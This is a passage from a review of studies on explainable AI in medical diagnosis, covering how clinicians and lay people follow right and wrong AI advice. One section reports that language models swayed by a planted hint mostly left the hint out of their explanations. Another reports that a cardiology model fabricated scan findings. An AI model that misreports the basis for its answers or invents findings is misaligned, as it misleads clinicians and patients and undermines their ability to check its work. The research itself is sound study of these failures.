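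To make the newer system more accurate, the researchers had also added a separate output that learned the diagnosis directly, partly from images on which nobody had marked any features. The diagnosis therefore no longer followed from a count of features, and in principle the network could base it on something else. A dermatologist who found that a listed feature was missing could no longer conclude that the diagnosis was unfounded. The explanations had become less faithful in this respect, yet the dermatologists did better with them. This fits Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness matters less than whether people can check the answer, but too many other things changed for it to be strong evidence.

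Another weakness of both studies is that the explanations always came last, after participants had already seen the lesions and had some practice with the system. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the research they cite is on radiology. Even if participants didn't remember a particular mole, they may have got better at the task or more used to following the advice.

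The 2024 study used the same order and found almost no gain, so order alone does not guarantee one. But its participants had already searched every lesion for features in the first round, so they may have had less to learn by the third. Giving half the participants the explanations first would have shown how much of each result was due to order.

### Errors when clinician and system disagree or agree

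Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024) responded to the first melanoma study in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, which sorted the errors clinicians make with AI by whether the clinician's unaided diagnosis was right and whether the AI's advice was right. In a reply, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who had worked on the original study, added a type of error that the comment had left out and also counted the correct decisions.

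In a true conflict error, the clinician is wrong and rejects correct AI advice. In a false conflict error, the clinician is right but switches to follow wrong AI advice. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong and the clinician keeps the wrong diagnosis. In a true confirmation error, the added type, both are right but the clinician changes to a wrong diagnosis.

The counts below compare the first round with the third, in which clinicians had explanations:

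| Clinician alone | Advice | Right final diagnosis | Wrong final diagnosis | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 199 | 160 | True conflict |
| Right | Wrong | 82 | 64 | False conflict |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 131 | False confirmation |
| Right | Right | 795 | 58 | True confirmation |

With the advice, clinicians' accuracy rose from 70% to 82% on cases where it was right and fell from 49% to 34% on cases where it was wrong. They did better overall because the advice was right in 80% of cases.

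These figures show the combined effect of advice and explanations. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Wies and colleagues looked at the 359 cases in which a clinician was initially wrong and the advice was right. Of these, 170 ended in error with the advice alone and 160 with explanations added. They conclude that the explanations prevented ten true conflict errors, which is possible, but such a small difference could easily be due to chance or to the extra practice. Clinicians also agreed with wrong advice 4.8 percentage points more often when they had explanations. That would be about 14 more errors over the 296 cases with wrong advice, although this increase could also be due to chance.

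Rosenbacke (2025) goes further in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, claiming that false conflict errors in the same data "negated most improvements in True Conflict cases". The counts for all clinicians do not support this. Advice led clinicians to correct 199 wrong diagnoses and abandon 64 right ones, so false conflict errors cancelled about a third of the improvement.

The claim does hold for the 15 clinicians who had been more accurate than the system when working alone. Advice corrected 7 of their wrong diagnoses and led to 12 false conflict errors, and their total errors rose from 26 to 38. Rosenbacke and Wies both conclude from this that the best clinicians lose accuracy. But the researchers identified the best clinicians by their first-round scores on about 14 lesions each. Some of them had probably been lucky and would have scored lower next time with or without AI.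 For the same reason, some of the weakest clinicians would have improved anyway.

Changes of mind between rounds weeks apart are also not always due to the advice. In the 58 true confirmation errors, clinicians switched away from a correct diagnosis even though the system agreed with it. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused these errors. Ordinary inconsistency seems at least as likely, and it would explain some of the other switches too.

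False confirmation errors made up 131 of the 413 errors, or 32%. In Rosenbacke's study of 11 physicians diagnosing ear infections in children, they made up more than two-thirds. These errors are hard to catch because a clinician who agrees with the AI has no reason to look again. In *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025), Rosenbacke and colleagues advise physicians to decide before consulting the AI and then examine its explanations critically. Deciding first may protect a right diagnosis from wrong advice, but it can't correct a mistake that the physician and the AI share. An explanation might help correct it by listing a feature that is plainly absent. In the melanoma study, however, clinicians with explanations corrected only 19 of the 150 diagnoses that they and the system both got wrong.

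### Faulty advice and experience

Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, that experience does not protect clinicians from wrong advice. They asked 155 people, from beginners to dermoscopy users with more than ten years' experience, to choose among seven diagnoses for each lesion. The AI showed a probability for each diagnosis. With normal advice, the median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 points. When the researchers altered the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest, it fell by 6.3 points instead. Participants at every level of experience did worse with the faulty advice than without it.

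Random mistakes ought to be easier to notice than a model's natural ones, which often involve lesions that look alike. Even so, the participants followed many of the random mistakes. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a similar result from a pilot study of general practitioners judging skin lesions. Wrong advice lowered their share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while their confidence in their decisions went up.

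In a larger test by Tschandl and colleagues with 302 participants, the least experienced gained the most from normal advice. The most experienced gained about 13 points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI, which would also protect them from some of its errors.

For some lesions in the same test, participants saw similar cases instead of probabilities. The similar cases did not improve accuracy. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a lesion when shown similar cases, compared with 4.6 seconds when shown probabilities, and they looked at fewer similar cases as the test went on.

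Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations could reduce the harm from faulty advice, but they found another use for them. Grad-CAM maps showed that their network gave unusual weight to the skin around one type of lesion, actinic keratosis, which is caused by long-term sun damage. The researchers taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and the share of these lesions that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The researchers had interpreted the maps beforehand and turned them into a rule that could be applied without the AI, so the students did not have to judge whether any particular piece of advice was right.

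## Skin disease diagnosed by primary care physicians and by lay people

Nearly all the participants in the melanoma studies were dermatologists, who could judge whether a feature the system listed was there. Primary care physicians also diagnose moles and rashes but know less dermatology, and lay people can now photograph a mole and check it with an AI tool. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on both groups.

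The detailed figures come from this preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, repeats the two main results for lay people with rounded numbers.

### Four forms of advice in two orders

In 2024, the researchers recruited 623 lay people online and taught them a common checklist for melanoma, which includes asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. The participants then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

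The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed their three most likely diagnoses in order, without a patient history or an examination. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer). On average, the AI's diagnosis was correct for 9.5 of the 12 photographs, or 79%. A separate group of 320 medical students did the same task.

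Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale. Some participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice and a second one afterwards (human first). The rest saw the advice immediately, gave a diagnosis, then reconsidered it after the advice was hidden (AI first). Only the human-first participants gave an unaided answer, so the reported changes in accuracy for each form of advice come from them.

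Xu and colleagues produced the rationales by giving GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, the photograph and their own classifier's diagnosis, and asking it for the reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so the rationales were not faithful explanations. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V got the same request and so argued for the wrong disease. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

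The similar images had the same limitation, because they all showed the disease the classifier predicted. With either explanation, a participant could detect a wrong prediction only by noticing that the reasons or images did not fit the photograph.

### Lay people and persuasive rationales

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for each form of advice:

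| What people saw | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Rationales produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who got a case wrong after wrong advice had agreed with it. Compared with advice alone, rationales therefore led people to accept about 5 more of every 100 right answers from the AI and 6 or 7 more of every 100 wrong ones. They did not make people any better at telling when the AI was right.

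Neither of these differences was statistically significant by itself (P = 0.18 for right advice and 0.11 for wrong advice), but their combined effect was. The gap between people's results with right and wrong advice was 11 points wider with rationales than with advice alone (95% interval 1 to 22 points). This is reasonable evidence that rationales made lay people follow the AI more, but the amount of harm is very uncertain.

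Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. Lay people gained about 11 points more from rationales than from heat maps when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, and lost 12 points more with rationales when the advice was wrong but the explanation was good. These are two of many comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. But the second resembles Kayser and colleagues' result on chest X-rays, where accurate descriptions made wrong advice more convincing.

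In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. Its rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma and could see it in the photograph, but they probably did not know how often harmless moles are asymmetric too. The AI rarely invented features in its rationales, but it often cited criteria that the photograph only partly met.

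Rationales still had the best average result, because the AI was right in five cases out of six. If the figures in the table are taken at face value, lay people would do better with rationales than with advice alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. They would have scored 83% by accepting every answer, compared with the roughly 77% they scored with rationales.

The average also doesn't show which mistakes the AI prevented. Advice improved lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be due to chance. It mainly prevented false alarms, which is useful, but a person who mistakes a melanoma for a mole may not see a doctor in time.

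People diagnosing themselves seldom have just two answers to choose from. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomised comparison in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right 22.8% of the time with an AI tool, 7.9% with a web search, and 36.2% with an interface that used panels of dermatologists instead of AI. The AI tool made people more confident but did not improve their understanding of what care to seek.

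### What physicians gained

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the right diagnosis was among their three only 16.1% of the time. Advice raised these figures to about 33% and 60%. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| What physicians saw | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 | +1.8 |
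| With a heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 | +2.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | +2.4 |
| With a written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 | +3.5 |

Rationales helped physicians least but gave lay people the highest average gain. Physicians did best on their first diagnosis when given only the model's prediction, but heat maps worked best for their full list of diagnoses. Zewe's statement for MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" is therefore true only of the first diagnosis.

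For the first diagnosis, the difference of 8.1 points between advice alone and rationales was not statistically significant (interval −4.4 to 20.7). The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of advice and order, about 19 in each. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or produced one by chance. It does not establish that rationales harmed physicians, but it gives no sign that explanations improved their first diagnoses.

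The physicians' confidence rose most with rationales, even though their accuracy rose least. Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was higher with rationales (0.49) than without AI (0.08), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This could be valuable because a physician who knows which diagnoses to doubt can refer those patients or order more tests.

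There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. The reported P values suggest that the researchers compared each physician's average confidence with their overall accuracy. If so, the result means that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but it doesn't show whether each physician was more confident when they were right. Also, nearly all the physicians must have scored very low without AI, which left little variation in accuracy that could correlate with their confidence.

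### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

Wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on physicians' accuracy, with an estimated change of about 2 points or less for every form of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's mistakes.

Another possible explanation, inferred here from the published averages, is that the physicians had very few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Each saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. If they answered 11.5% of those cases correctly before seeing the advice, there was one such answer for every three or four physicians. Lay people, who were correct about 70% of the time, would have had more than one each.

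Wrong advice with a rationale lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points, or roughly 30% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. The experiment was too small to detect a drop of that size, because its comparison of rationales with advice alone had a margin of error of about 12 points either way when the advice was wrong.

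Accuracy also doesn't show when physicians replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first suspects psoriasis, and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, they have followed wrong advice, but their accuracy score stays the same. To find out how often this happened, the researchers would have to count the physicians who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

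The physicians may still have resisted wrong advice, but if so, they seem to have resisted a great deal of correct advice too. They scored about 33%, when they could have expected to score 79% by following the advice every time. If they were right in 11.5% of the cases with wrong advice, their first diagnosis was right in only about 39% of the cases with correct advice. This is also an inference, but it suggests substantial under-reliance.

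The physicians' full lists suggest a milder form of it. By the same calculation, when the AI's advice was right, they included the right diagnosis among their three in about 71% of cases. They must often have added the AI's suggestion below a diagnosis of their own. In a clinic, that might be enough to make them order the right test.

Some caution about this AI was also reasonable, because its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 48% in the researchers' own tests. They chose the photographs so that participants would see it perform better. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite, the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin grew when the AI was right only 47% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, that gap went from 4.6 to 2.9 points, though neither gap was statistically significant.

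### Expertise and deference

Lay people and physicians did very different tasks, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to expertise alone. The medical students are a fairer comparison because they diagnosed the same diseases as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. Participants who scored higher on three short reasoning puzzles were also less likely to be deferential.

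This definition doesn't distinguish following the AI from being bad at the task. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two cases wrong, and would then count as deferential. The chance is 9% for a lay person who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect how much dermatology they knew rather than how readily they followed advice.

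The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were worse at the task to begin with. Before they saw any advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. Among physicians, the gap was 19 percentage points. Some gap was inevitable, because weaker participants are more likely to err on both cases where the advice was wrong, whatever they think of the AI.

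However, deferential lay people also gained more from the AI, 9.3 points compared with 3.8 for the others. The definition of deferential can't explain this, since it selects people who did badly on some cases. They probably did follow the AI more, and benefited because it was usually right. In Tschandl and colleagues' study of skin lesions, the least experienced participants also gained most from normal advice. So the people who benefit most from an AI on average may be the least able to notice its mistakes.

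### Asking for a diagnosis first

Orson Xu, the lead author, attributes the contrast between the groups to how people use an explanation. He told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. He told Columbia DBMI that for someone with less experience, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

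This account fits the results for lay people well. For physicians, it explains their rejection of correct advice better than their resistance to incorrect advice. Physicians who check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind catch its mistakes if that diagnosis is correct. In this experiment, their diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so checking against it would mostly have led them to rank a correct suggestion below an incorrect one.

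A person therefore needs knowledge of the particular subject, as well as general medical training, to check an explanation. Laughlin's conditions for demonstrating an answer include a similar requirement. The melanoma experiments also suggest that subject knowledge helps, since dermatologists with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain slightly more from Chanda and colleagues' explanations.

If forming an opinion first protects people from persuasive mistakes, users should enter a diagnosis before the software shows its advice. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians. People who see the advice first have no answer of their own to defend, and the explanation may influence what they notice in the photograph. For example, an ambiguous border may look irregular to someone who has just read an explanation that mentions an irregular border.

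The evidence that order matters is weaker than the argument for it. Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the increase was not statistically significant for any form of advice. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, for those with rationales, which is three or four people in a group of 19. Classifying a person as deferential also depends on only two or three cases.

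Whether participants saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis also had no detectable effect on final accuracy. The difference was 0.5 points for lay people (interval about ±2) and 2 points for physicians (about ±7). The software hid the advice before the AI-first participants gave their final answer, which may have reduced the advice's influence. But radiologists in the Milan mammogram study followed altered advice about as often whether they saw it before or after making their own reading.

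Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice also does little to protect people who are usually wrong on their own, as these physicians were. Committing to a wrong diagnosis may make correct advice harder to accept.

Zewe writes that the AI could reduce this risk by suggesting other conditions to consider after the physician makes a first diagnosis. The physicians already seem to have used the advice partly in this way, by adding the AI's diagnosis to their lists. Xu and colleagues also propose that, when a clinician and the AI disagree, the software could show more evidence, such as similar images or conflicting features, but their experiment did not test this. GPT-4V's instructions did not allow it to list features that count against the AI's diagnosis, though such a list would give people a reason to reject the diagnosis when it is wrong.

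## Radiologists given a language model's step-by-step reasoning

Written rationales did not appear to improve primary care physicians' first diagnoses in Xu and colleagues' study. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report that radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning made more correct diagnoses than those who saw its usual short answer. They conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Few experiments with clinicians have produced such a favourable result for explanations, but the detailed figures support a different account of the gain.

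### Four groups and twenty cases

In an online study in November 2025, US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of published quizzes. The 101 radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short clinical description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

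The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The researchers prompted the model for a diagnosis in one group, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) in another, and a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation in the third.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Ranked differential | Step-by-step reasoning |
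|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | – | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | – | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| 95% interval for the gain | – | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the differential (P = 0.004) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (P = 0.040). The second comparison is more relevant here because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the explanation. Its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, this difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081).

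"Diagnosis only" is also a loose description, because some of those answers included a brief explanation. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the short answer names the main findings and the disease they suggest. The experiment therefore partly compares a long rationale with a short one.

GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementary performance.

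### Where the extra correct diagnoses came from

If reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, they should have followed wrong advice less often when they had it. Spitzer and colleagues report how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, according to whether its diagnosis and its explanation were correct:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Diagnosis only | Ranked differential | Step-by-step reasoning |
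|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% without it. Reasoning appears to reduce over-reliance only when compared with the ranked differential, whose first diagnosis radiologists often accepted even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases seems complete, which discourages people from thinking of others. This is a reason to be wary of ranked lists, but it doesn't show that reasoning helps radiologists notice mistakes.

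The counts here are calculated from the percentages and group sizes. When shown only the diagnosis, radiologists followed right advice in 320 of 360 decisions (88.9%) and wrong advice in 34 of 120 (28.3%). When also shown the reasoning, they followed right advice in 340 of 368 (92.4%) and wrong advice in 28 of 92 (30.4%).

These counts show how much the cases with right advice contributed to each group's joint accuracy, the *p·h* part of the formula:

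Diagnosis only: 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7%

Step-by-step reasoning: 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9%

The 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire reported gain. About 4.4 of those points come from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it had to explain its steps. The other 2.8 come from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. Cases with wrong advice added about the same amount to both groups' accuracy. The reasoning group had four such cases and the other group had five, so the reasoning group's success rate on them may have been slightly higher, but the cases were not the same.

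The one extra correct case could easily be luck. If asking for steps does make a model more accurate, a hospital could have the software write out the steps and show clinicians only the diagnosis, and none of the 4.4 points would depend on anyone reading the explanation.

Errors in the reasoning also made little difference to what the radiologists did. Judging from the counts, half of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses in this format came with a wrong explanation. Radiologists accepted these diagnoses slightly more often than the ones with a correct explanation. They were right to accept them, and may have recognised the disease themselves. But if they had been checking the reasoning to decide whether to follow the advice, they would presumably have rejected more of these diagnoses.

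### Two attempts to compare like with like

GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats, so Spitzer and colleagues made two further checks. In the first, they kept only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the diagnosis only, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the differential. The researchers report no significant effect of reasoning in this comparison, and note that it excludes cases where the AI's support made more of a difference.

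This check also can't show whether reasoning helped radiologists reject wrong advice, only whether it made them accept right advice more readily. The published percentages fit only eight cases, and they are too high for GPT-4 to have been wrong in any of them. Radiologists with the differential usually followed GPT-4's first answer when it was wrong, so even one such case among the eight would have kept their score below 95.8%.

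The second check is more favourable to the researchers' conclusion. They estimated each format's effect with a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Reasoning still did better than the diagnosis alone, with a coefficient of 0.504 (interval 0.094 to 0.914), which multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.7. A radiologist with a 75% chance of being right when given only the diagnosis would have an 83% chance with reasoning.

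The regression is decent evidence that GPT-4's extra correct case does not explain the whole gain. But as reported, it estimates a single effect of reasoning across cases with right and wrong advice. Radiologists could produce that effect by accepting right advice more often, without catching any more of GPT-4's errors, and the counts above suggest that this is roughly what happened.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a more direct test, in which physicians saw a language model's answer before their second attempt at each diagnosis and its reasoning before their third. When the researchers classed the model's response as biased, the physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio interval from about 7 to almost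 7,000, so showing the reasoning could still have a useful benefit.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A language model's step-by-step explanation may not show how the model reached its diagnosis. Language models write their output in order, with each word depending on the words before it. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 first states that the patient probably has metastatic ocular melanoma, a cancer that has spread from the eye, and then lists its reasons. Because the listed reasons come after the diagnosis, they can't have influenced it.

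The reasons a model writes before its answer may or may not influence that answer. Researchers can test this by removing one of the cited findings from the question and asking again. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and cites fever, cough and crackling sounds in the chest. If it still diagnoses pneumonia when the fever is left out, it did not need the fever to reach that answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 medical exam questions. The models gave up to five reasons before each answer and quoted the part of the question that each reason relied on. Deleting one of these quotations changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 questions and found that removing a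 cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

The other reasons may still have mattered despite these low percentages. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease, so a doctor who lost one would usually give the same diagnosis too. This may also explain why, in Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. They suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts, but it could equally be that models answer correctly more often when a question has many clues.

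Their 23.3% could also be too high. When they put the same question to a model ten times, its answers sometimes differed, and the least consistent model gave matching answers in only 73% of runs. Some of the answers that changed after a deletion may have changed anyway.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to explain away, in which they added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Since the questions were otherwise unchanged, the hint must have caused most of the new answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Similarly, if a referring doctor's mistaken suspicion appeared in a hospital patient's notes, a model might repeat the mistake and justify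 it entirely from the patient's symptoms.

Not every test found hidden influences. Afolabi and colleagues also tried to bias the models by showing them examples in which the correct answer was always option B, but this had almost no effect.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanations imply it does. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, though with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower, so more capable models do not always give more faithful explanations.

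Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations do little to help people verify how a model reasoned. Fok and Weld point out that people can still check whether such an explanation is a sound argument. But a sound argument doesn't guarantee that the model used it, or that the model's next diagnosis will have a sound basis.

### Claims about the image and the patient's record

How far a clinician can check whether a rationale's argument holds depends on what it claims. Radiologists are best placed to check claims about an image, especially when the finding is easy to recognise and settles the diagnosis, as a broken rib does.

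In Spitzer and colleagues' example, the patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in the right eye socket, masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. GPT-4's reasoning lists all of these findings, but the written case description had already listed them. Checking them therefore wouldn't tell a radiologist whether GPT-4 had learned anything from the image.

The findings also don't distinguish the right diagnosis from a wrong one. The patient had melanoma of the eye. In the ranked differential, GPT-4 used the same findings to rank metastatic carcinoma, a different cancer, first, and it left out melanoma. Both rationales describe the patient accurately. To choose between them, the radiologist has to know which disease better explains the findings.

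Claims about a patient's record are easier to settle, since the record either contains the finding or doesn't. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists used a language model called AMIE and found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. One fabrication was an abnormality of the heart's muscle wall, attributed to a scan whose report did not mention it. The cardiologists identified most of the fabrications, often described them as mild, and found that AMIE corrected itself when asked about them.

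Written reasons have an advantage over heat maps because a false statement in a rationale is a specific error that the clinician can find. But looking up each claim can't reveal a relevant finding that the model left out, such as a normal blood result that counts against its diagnosis. To notice that, the clinician also has to read the patient's record.

### Cited sources

Some rationales also cite guidelines or textbooks for their medical claims, so a doctor can read the cited passage instead of relying on the model's knowledge or their own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what physicians do with such citations. Chanda also led the melanoma studies with dermatologist-like explanations.

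The team built CORA, a system that searches dermatology texts for relevant passages, gives them to a language model and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

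The physicians judged that only 60.6% of the cited passages supported the answer, and for about a fifth of the questions the majority found no supporting passage. These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA's search had rated its own results sufficient. The paper also cites earlier assessments in which language models' medical citations often failed to support the attached claims, or even contradicted them.

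Even so, the physicians' judgements helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. CORA made 24 errors on 192 questions. It was right on 92.9% of the 154 questions for which the majority found a supporting passage (11 errors), and on 65.8% of the other 38 (13 errors).

The physicians' final answers largely followed these judgements:

| | Found a supporting passage | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
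| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when they saw no support for it in the citations, but when they thought they saw support, they gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. They seem to have used the citations largely as intended, and their mistakes were mainly in judging what counted as support.

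Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Suppose the question is which drug suits a pregnant woman with acne, and the model recommends doxycycline, which doctors avoid in pregnancy. A passage saying that doxycycline treats acne would be accurate and on topic, but would not show that the drug suits her. CORA's citations may be especially prone to this problem because Llama 4, which produced the answers in this experiment, scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on the wider question set when given no passages. It may often have answered from its training and then listed passages on the same subject.

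The table doesn't prove that apparent support caused physicians to change their answers. They judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations led physicians to catch more errors or fewer. The researchers propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

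### Advice with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice more cleanly by planting errors and randomly choosing who sees them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

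Expert reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses and reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the recommendations were faulty, so if the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

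The course evidently did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have on their own.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 trained physicians. This time everyone received three faulty recommendations out of six, and half the physicians also saw information about how accurate the advice was likely to be. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9), so at least some of the harm could be avoided without a longer explanation of the diagnosis.

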